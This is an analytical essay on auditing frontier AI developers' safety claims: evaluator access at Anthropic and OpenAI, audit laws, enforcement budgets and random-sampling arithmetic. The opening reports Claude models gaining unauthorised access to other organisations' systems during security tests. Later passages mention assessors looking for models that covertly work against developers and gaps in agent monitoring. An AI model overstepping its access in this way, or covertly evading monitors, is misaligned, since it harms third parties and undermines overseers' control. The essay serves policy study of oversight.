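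In another case, Anthropic found its own mistake while preparing to be reviewed. On July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan, and found no other incident as severe or worse.

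Anthropic caught this error itself when it rechecked the records because it expected to hand them over to METR. Similarly, some lobbyists corrected their filings when they faced the prospect of a GAO review. Counting only what auditors find would therefore understate the benefit of audits.

Companies also sometimes disclose embarrassing facts that outsiders were unlikely to discover. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its filters for blocking help with making biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web reported. An auditor who had asked for the filter logs from a few randomly chosen days might have found the gap many months earlier.

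Staff from METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

### Who chooses the auditors and who pays them

These reviews began before Anthropic or OpenAI announced its current arrangements, which let some outsiders work inside the company. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But the two companies still choose who reviews them, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* points out.

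Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was developing three tiers of access for evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports. METR is in the third tier, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and similar rights to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

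METR's six embedded staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. It cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

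In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than to auditing.

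Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can see the report before publication and ask Transluce to remove non-public information.

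| Evaluator | Scale | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, with some exclusions | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Redactions, but Apollo can explain the limits of its work |
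| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models removes a large part of the public benefit. A company's most capable models are often unreleased, and readers know least about them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That could be useful if the committee acts on bad news, but the committee is part of the organisation under review. Customers, journalists and other developers would not hear about a false claim about these models, so it would do little harm to OpenAI's reputation.

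OpenAI can also ask for delays. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods before publication as well as redactions. A short delay may give the company time to fix a security flaw before attackers learn of it, but a long one could keep a finding from the public until the model is out of date.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. The researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive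 conversation. This may well deter an employee who wants to report that a published claim is false.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It has also set up a process for assessors to get a company statement about things they have learned informally. This could help assessors use a tip without exposing its source, but they would still be relying on the company's own account, which an audit is supposed to check.

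Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise, but praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and notes that it let them in voluntarily. That judgment seems fair. The assessments had barely begun by early December, so they can be judged only by their terms so far.

Payment also varies. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fee for its work, though companies give it access to models and credit for using them. Transluce accepts nothing from OpenAI for the pilot except computing costs, equipment and temporary workspace. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude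 Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. A paid contract with a major customer is hard to reconcile with that. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not exist yet. The Gujarat experiment supports this preference, since auditors there became far more truthful under a package of reforms that included assigned clients and payment from a central fund.

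### How much assurance an audit can give

Developers could describe almost any of these arrangements as an independent audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell them apart. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, they have more access and examine more of the organisation. Checking becomes increasingly continuous at the third and fourth levels, and at the fourth the auditor should be able to detect even a determined attempt at deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

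A review of one internal document, like the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, is useful but offers little protection against a company that lies to its reviewers. METR's embedded team at Anthropic should offer more protection because it can compare the company's reports with its internal records. The team still cannot see everything, so a determined company might hide something from it.

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency cannot replace audits because many facts are confidential or take an expert to interpret. Anthropic's risk reports fit this argument. In August the company would not publish the examples that changed the reviewers' view of its monitoring. Even with every response to the staff survey, an ordinary reader of the February report might not have known how to assess the survey's design.

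Experts also need enough time to examine the evidence they can access, or they may overlook the parts that would expose a false statement. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated what had happened at OpenAI. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, reports that they had six days on site in total. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

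Homewood and colleagues, whose compliance reviews have a narrower aim, work through six practical questions:

- who should conduct the review
- what information the reviewer should see
- how the reviewer should assess compliance
- what to publish
- how the findings should affect decisions about developing and releasing models
- when to hold reviews

They suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each. A company could therefore start with a modest review and expand it, but it might instead choose the minimalist option every time and advertise that an outsider had reviewed its compliance.

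They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to cost money, create security risks and sometimes damage the company's reputation. The reputational damage is partly a benefit for an enforcer, because a company that loses nothing when a reviewer finds a breach has less reason to avoid one.

How findings affect decisions has received the least attention in practice. METR can tell the public that Anthropic may have crossed an early warning threshold, but it cannot make the company respond. Under Homewood and colleagues' approach, a developer could decide in advance what it will do if a reviewer finds a breach, such as delaying the next release until it has fixed the problem.

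### Laws that require or allow audits

Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of large frontier developers. The law, SB 315, requires annual audits from 2028 and sets penalties of up to $3 million. Developers must publish summaries and redacted reports, so if an auditor finds a false statement, that finding will become public unless it is redacted.

If every developer is audited every year, the audit probability is 100%, so the effect depends on the detection rate and on how much exposure costs the firm. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a false statement is worth $10 million and readers expose 5% of such statements. If auditors expose 80% of the false statements they examine, a false statement has an 81% chance of being exposed. To deter it, exposure must cost the firm about $12.3 million, or $9.3 million in lost reputation on top of the maximum fine. If auditors have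 poor access and expose only 20%, the chance falls to 24% and the reputational loss must be almost $39 million. Auditing every developer every year may deter less than auditing a few thoroughly.

Developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. But the law at least prevents them from avoiding audits altogether, which developers can still do under a voluntary scheme.

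California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have given developers a reason to be audited without requiring it. But developers would also have benefited from a certificate they didn't deserve, so the state would have had to supervise the certifiers closely.

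The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. A register would give the state a list of auditors to check and a place to record complaints, though it would not show whether an audit was any good. New York's experience with hiring software suggests that complaints alone would miss many poor audits, because the people affected rarely see the evidence.

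The European Union relies more on official powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

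The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect or misleading information, refusing access, or breaking the underlying rules. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion, hundreds of times the Illinois maximum. A fine that large could deter lying even if the Commission evaluated few models, as long as companies believed it would detect a false statement and impose the fine.

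Illinois has chosen universal audits. The assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, and the Commission's evaluations are targeted, since officials begin them when they lack information or suspect a danger. None of these regimes selects developers or claims at random, but any of them could with little change to the law. An Illinois auditor could test claims drawn at random from all of a developer's safety documentation, and the Commission could request the evidence for a few randomly chosen statements each year.

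The voluntary assessments also lack surprise. Evaluators and developers negotiate the scope beforehand, so the developer knows which models, files and employees the evaluators will see. The developer does need time to prepare secure access, but it could agree to give access to a broad set of records and learn only later which claims the evaluator had chosen to check against them.

### Objections to relying on these audits

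TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objects that AI auditing has no settled standards. Anthropic largely agrees. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Without standards, two competent auditors might reach different verdicts, and a developer could prefer the more favourable one.

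This objection is stronger against grading a company's overall safety than against checking its factual claims. METR did not need an industry standard to notice that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", but it had to use its own judgement to decide whether the risk was low. Readers who distrust that judgement have little else to rely on. Laws could therefore begin by requiring auditors to check factual claims, and leave broader verdicts until the field has had more practice. Some standards are also appearing. Transluce will document its working conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which covers the minimum conditions an evaluator needs.

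A more troubling objection is that auditors need the developer's permission to continue. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

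METR's record is a partial answer. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and again in October, the second time in a review that Anthropic had the right to block. It also has other funding, and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR has not yet told Anthropic in any of its reviews that a model was too dangerous to keep using. A company might tolerate criticism of its methods from a reviewer who accepts its conclusion, but react differently to one who threatens a product worth billions.

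Mandatory audits reduce this dependence only if the developer cannot easily replace a strict auditor. A regulator could assign auditors, or at least require a developer to explain publicly why it dismissed one. It could also give auditors a legal right to access, so a developer that stopped cooperating would face a penalty as well as bad publicity.

Developers might also do the minimum by hiring the least demanding auditor and providing only the required documents. One New York employer did something similar when it published a bias audit based on made-up applicants with random scores. Detailed rules about audits would help, but a company with good lawyers can comply with them while giving the auditor little useful information.

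Public scrutiny can be useful here because outsiders without access to a developer's logs can still read that an auditor had only six days or that the company refused to let it interview staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. If every audit report had to include such details, journalists and watchdogs could pick out weak audits from public documents, a task they have been good at. They could also compare developers, which would make a minimal audit more embarrassing.

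Even an excellent audit may test a developer against a framework that demands very little. The Midas Project thinks this is true of Anthropic's framework for SB 53. Many readers would take a favourable report to mean that the developer's models were safe, so the audit might do harm by making a weak policy seem credible.

Auditors can limit this danger by reporting what the framework required as well as whether the company met it. They can also assess whether the framework is adequate, as METR does to some extent when it examines the reasoning behind Anthropic's risk ratings. But a private auditor has no obvious authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Legislators would have to set minimum requirements for a passing audit to guarantee more than that the developer kept its own promises.

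Auditors also add a security risk, since they hold information that competitors and hostile governments want. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. When auditors work on the developer's premises and equipment, as Transluce will at OpenAI, less confidential material leaves the building. However, the developer can also observe what the auditors open and search for, which could reveal the claims they doubt before they have finished checking them.

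## Whether audits cost more than enforcement budgets allow

Giving every major developer an embedded team like METR's at Anthropic would take a large share of the world's specialists. It would also take money that an enforcer could otherwise spend on investigating accidents, answering complaints and going to court.

### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Placing a team of six at each of five developers would take 30 people, more than Apollo's entire staff. The field has probably grown since then, but good auditors take longer to train than their salaries take to fund.

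Illinois will need auditors for AI developers by 2028, but James and Chase Malackowski argue in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) that the profession described in the law does not exist. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, show competence in frontier AI safety and share no financial interest with the developer, but the state has no licence, register or disciplinary board for such auditors. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written policy but have not yet built AI expertise into their methods. Specialised AI evaluators have the expertise, but they mostly test models, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit.

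The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would gain from a new profession. They may also exaggerate the conflict of interest, since a research relationship need not be financial and METR accepts no fees for its reviews. Their main point still seems right, because an accounting firm could confirm that OpenAI held a meeting before a release but might not notice that the attendees had considered the wrong test.

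A shortage of qualified assessors can also excuse developers from being checked. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo external evaluation, but Brundage and colleagues note that this duty may depend on whether a signatory can find qualified assessors. They think existing organisations could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest level of assurance, but could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels.

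### Small agencies

An enforcer may have little money, as California's figures show. In August 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that SB 53 would cost the state's Department of Justice about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for consultants and eight staff, including lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. They would set up reporting channels, review incidents, investigate developers, publish reports and enforce the law. The department said it could not absorb the cost without extra funding.

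The governor proposed a budget of $1.3 billion and 6,093 positions for the whole department in 2026–27, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). SB 53's $2 million would be about 0.15% of that budget. The state could clearly afford more, but the department also has to pay for work on consumer fraud, civil rights, firearms and many other areas, each with its own supporters in the legislature.

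The $2 million estimate does not show what an audit programme would cost the state. When the committee made the estimate, the bill still required yearly audits from 2030, but developers would have hired the auditors, and the committee gave no separate figure for the state's share of the work. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the $2 million for the final bill, after the legislature had dropped the audits. The office was quoting the earlier estimate, so the unchanged figure does not show that the audits would have cost the state nothing. Its analysis also gave no figure for costs to the state's emergency services office, which had by then taken over the incident reports.

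A dedicated regulator could cost several times as much. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate of $7.5 million to $15 million a year for a board that California once considered creating to set standards for children's use of AI. They also point to the environmental studies that US federal agencies must do for major projects as an example of how official reviews can grow. By 2014, an average study took 1,675 days, and costs ranged from $250,000 to $2 million. If an AI audit took that long, the developer would have replaced the model well before the audit ended.

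Companies bear costs too. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of startups and small AI companies, calls the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. But only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must undergo the audits, and they can afford lawyers. Kudon's objection would be much stronger if a legislature lowered that threshold. Brundage and colleagues also worry that small startups might give up launching products if they had to undergo even a basic audit.

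### Audits that repay their cost

Some audits save more money than they cost. In the Indonesian road experiment, each audit cost $335, including the auditors' salaries, and Olken estimated that it reduced theft by $468. Villagers also spent time worth about $31 at extra meetings, which brings the total cost to about $366.

This comparison counts every dollar officials didn't steal as a saving for the public. Olken also did a stricter calculation that counted the officials' lost income as a cost to society and included the economic harm of raising taxes to fund the audits. The audits still produced a net gain because they led to better roads. Olken estimated that stealing a dollar's worth of gravel or other materials cost villagers $3.41 in benefits, since a road with too little material wears out sooner. The projects' benefits rose by $1,213 per village, against $500 in audit costs, including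 $134 for the harm from taxation, and $468 in lost income for officials. The net gain was $245 per village.

Olken warns that these figures are more speculative than the main results. They also depend on how much the audits reduced theft, which the experiment measured imprecisely. If the true effect was half the estimate, each audit would have saved $234 and cost $335, losing money on the simpler comparison.

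Tax audits have a better record. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, found that each dollar the US tax authority spent on audits initially brought in an average of $2.17. Audited people then paid at least three times that sum in extra tax in later years. Audits of people in the top tenth by income returned a total of over $12 per dollar.

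A finance ministry can treat tax auditors as an investment because they bring in revenue, but it can't expect the same return from auditors of safety statements. The state earns nothing when a developer accurately describes how it monitors its models, and a successful audit programme collects few fines. The benefit is a lower risk of accidents, and most of that benefit would go to people outside the agency that pays for the audits.

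That benefit could still be large. An audit programme that cost $1 million a year would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. But nobody could detect such a small change in the risk of a rare event, so enforcers could not prove to a sceptical legislator that audits achieve it. The case for safety audits has to rest on whether they catch false statements, which an enforcer can measure, and on a judgement about how much harm false statements do.

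### What a small sample can find

An auditor does not have to check every claim in a developer's safety documentation. If a share q of the claims are false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

The term (1 − q)^n is the chance that every claim in the sample is true. The table shows how many checks the auditor needs.

| Share of claims that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
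|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply the same arithmetic to a proposed audit in which auditors question AI researchers in person to find out whether they understand the work AI systems have done for them. If the researchers would fail on 25% of their projects, 17 random audits per quarter would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, which would trigger closer scrutiny. For lower failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues suggest also looking for warning signs.

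Random checks therefore find widespread misreporting cheaply. They can also show that misreporting is probably rare. If 59 checks find nothing false, the enforcer can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the claims are false, whether the developer made 500 claims or 5,000.

These numbers are correct only if auditors recognise every false claim in the sample. If they expose only 80% of the false claims they examine, they need 74 checks instead of 59 when 5% of claims are false, and 373 instead of 299 when 1% are. Spending on better access may then achieve more than spending on more checks.

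A sample is much worse at finding a single serious lie. Suppose a developer publishes 200 claims and one is false, such as a claim that it tested a dangerous model before using it internally. An auditor who checks 20 claims at random has a 10% chance of including that one, and would have to check 190 for a 95% chance. The developer could also pad the report with 200 true but trivial claims, which would cut the chance of finding the lie in 20 checks to 5%.

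The auditor can reduce this problem by checking important claims more often. Suppose the auditor puts the 20 of the original 200 claims that would do the most harm if false in a separate group, then draws 10 claims from that group and 10 from the remaining 180. A lie in the first group now has a 50% chance of being checked instead of 10%, while the chance for each of the other claims falls from 10% to about 6%. Padding no longer helps the developer much, because trivial claims go into the larger group.

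Checking all 20 serious claims would guarantee that the auditor examines the lie, but the developer would soon learn that nobody checks the rest. Checking some claims at random in both groups avoids this. It also lets the enforcer estimate the overall error rate, as long as it adjusts for the groups' different odds of being checked. In this example, each serious claim in the sample represents two claims, and each of the others represents 18.

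### Auditing every developer

Illinois's law probably covers only a handful of developers today, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. With so few firms, an enforcer could visit all of them every year and save money by checking only a sample of each firm's claims.

If each check took one auditor two days, and a day cost $2,000 with overheads, checking 59 claims at one developer would cost $236,000. These assumptions are invented, and a claim about a meeting would take less time to check than one about a year of monitoring logs. Checking 59 claims at each of five developers would cost $1.18 million and occupy two or three full-time auditors. Checking 299 at each would cost about $6 million and occupy around 14 auditors.

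The smaller programme would use more than half of the $2 million that California's Department of Justice expected to spend on SB 53 each year. An agency that paid for it from its existing budget would have to give up a lot of other work. But $236,000 is about 0.05% of the annual revenue of a developer that barely meets the $500 million threshold, so whether the programme is affordable depends largely on whether the agency or the developers pay for it.

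The calculation leaves out the time auditors need to learn how a company works. Bodkin and colleagues would give auditors the kind of introduction a new technical employee receives, with access to training materials and source code. They also want auditors to rotate, so each new auditor would need the same introduction. An enforcer that changed its auditors every year to keep them from getting too friendly with a developer might spend more on introducing them to the company than on having them check it.

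Costs could also rise as the industry grows. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports a projection that about 30 models will exceed the laws' threshold for computing power by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Auditing each model separately would then become unaffordable. However, one developer can train many models, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with enough revenue. An auditor could draw one sample from everything a developer has published that year, at roughly the same cost for three models as for thirty. With more models, each claim would be less likely to be checked, so the auditor would need to sample more heavily from claims about the most dangerous ones.

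### Charging developers for the checks

Developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors, so the state avoids most of the cost. It still has to pay for staff with the time and expertise to read the full reports, which go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Otherwise, a report could describe a serious breach and nobody with the power to act would notice.

The state could instead charge developers and hire the auditors. New York's legislature has already accepted that developers should pay for their own supervision, and its method of collecting the money would suit audits too. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Department of Financial Services will divide the costs of administering the law among the large frontier developers. A developer that doesn't pay its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier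 model in the state. The Act does not list random audits among the new office's tasks, so New York might need another law before it could charge for them.

Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of money, including insurers, businesses that use AI in high-risk work, and a levy on the whole industry. They think even a small levy could pay for many more auditors. At 0.1% of revenue, for example, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would pay $500,000 a year, and one with $40 billion would pay $40 million. Two developers of the larger size would together pay nearly as much as the UK spends on its AI Security Institute.

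Insurers have a direct interest in accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. The Malackowskis cite a precedent from 1894, when an insurance investigator in Chicago opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Electrical faults were burning down buildings at the time, and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe. Insurers could learn from many fires which products were dangerous, but they have far less experience of AI catastrophes. Also, an insurer that caps its payout at $100 million has little reason to care whether an accident does $1 billion or $10 billion in damage.

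Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any particular source of money, because there is little evidence on which works best. One predictable advantage of a common fund like the one in Gujarat is that a finance ministry can't save money by cutting audits if the law reserves the levy for them.

Developers would still have some influence over a fund that depended on them. A company that paid half the levy might threaten to leave the state or lobby the legislature to reduce the levy. This is less dangerous than letting the company choose its auditor, because the company would have to oppose the whole programme in public instead of quietly replacing one strict reviewer.

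### Using past results to choose audits

An enforcer can get more compliance from a small budget by auditing firms with bad records more often. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, modelled an agency that rarely inspects firms on a good list and often inspects those on a bad list. A firm that fails an inspection goes onto the bad list, and can return to the good list by passing a later one.

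Suppose a firm gains $10 million a year from a false statement and loses $20 million if exposed. Assume also that readers never expose false statements, that audits always do, and that firms value next year's money at 90% of this year's. An enforcer that audits all firms at the same rate must audit 50% of them to deter lying. If it can afford to audit only 15%, every firm lies.

The enforcer now audits 10% of the firms on the good list and 30% of those on the bad list. Firms on the bad list do best to tell the truth, because passing an audit gets them back onto the good list. Over time, the share of firms on the bad list settles at about a quarter, so the enforcer still audits 15% of all firms. For the same money, a quarter of the statements are true instead of none.

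The improvement is real, but firms on the good list keep lying, and those on the bad list tell the truth so that they can later lie with less risk. An enforcer that wanted every statement to be true would still need more audits or heavier penalties. An enforcer overseeing five developers might also have only one or two on the bad list, and one audit could completely change the overall results.

Past results may be more useful for choosing which of a company's claims to check. If an auditor finds that two of a developer's claims about monitoring were false, next year's sample could include more claims about monitoring. The enforcer could also double the size of that sample at the developer's expense, which would give the developer another reason to be accurate. Neither step would work unless the original sample had included claims about monitoring, so some purely random checks are always necessary,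 even when the enforcer has a long record to use.

### Letting software do some of the checking

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply, such as testing models, compiling transparency reports, watching for incidents and notifying regulators. They generally disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI, but both think automation could make the dispute less bitter. They suggest that a law could take effect only once AI can do enough of the compliance work to bring the cost below a set level.

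If a legislature delayed audits until the software was good enough, developers could publish false statements without much risk in the meantime, and that period might include the release of some very dangerous models. The legislature could avoid this by having people check small samples at first, then increasing the number as software reduces the cost.

Automation could also make auditing harder. If developers can generate 1,000-page safety reports at almost no cost, an agency that relies on staff to read them will fall behind. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore think that automated compliance works best when regulators responsibly automate their own oversight.

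Software should help most with claims about large sets of records. If a developer says it monitored all internal use of a model, a program could compare every session with the monitoring log and find a single gap among thousands of sessions, which a check of a few randomly chosen days could miss. Anthropic's scan of about 481 million transcripts shows that checks on this scale are already possible. The auditor would still need to know that the developer had handed over all the records.

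Claims that depend on judgement will remain expensive to audit. AI agents were unreliable in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and an auditor who relied on an AI model made by the audited company would have another reason to doubt its output. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to prepare, but require them to base their conclusions on their own understanding.

An enforcer can also use random samples to test automated checks. If software gives the wrong answer for 10% of claims, a person who repeats 29 of its checks, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. This backcheck costs the same whether the software has checked 300 claims or 300,000.

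### Fines too small for audits to matter

More audits are a waste of money if exposure does the developer too little harm, and the three states' maximum fines are only $1 million to $3 million per violation.

A developer that barely meets the $500 million threshold takes in about $125 million a quarter. A $1 million fine would be 0.8% of that and a $3 million fine 2.4%, which its managers would notice. A developer with $10 billion in quarterly revenue takes in $1 million every 13 minutes and $3 million in about 40. Both companies face the same maximum fine, although the larger one may well gain far more by releasing a model a month early.

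If the only penalty were a $3 million fine, a false statement worth $10 million would be profitable even if the enforcer audited every developer and caught every lie. With a $30 million penalty, auditing half of the developers would make the same statement unprofitable on average, provided auditors exposed 80% of the false statements they examined.

An enforcer with a small budget should publish what its auditors find, because publishing adds little to the cost of an audit and the damage to a developer's reputation may cost the developer much more than the fine.

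The size of the fine also depends on how courts count violations. If a court treated ten false claims in one report as ten violations of New York's law, the maximum fine would be $28 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine), compared with $1 million if it treated the report as a single violation. An auditor who checks many claims could therefore increase both the possible fine and the chance of exposure, but no court has yet decided how to count such violations.

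A legislature could also set the maximum as a share of turnover, as the European Union has done. Larger fines are more expensive to enforce, because a company that could lose $400 million will fight much harder in court than one that could lose $1 million. California's Assembly committee estimated that running a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour, and the state would also have to pay its own lawyers. An agency with eight staff might spend years on a single case. It could reduce this risk by asking for a fine large enough to deter lying but well below the maximum, and by building the case on a claim that its auditor can prove false from the developer's own records.
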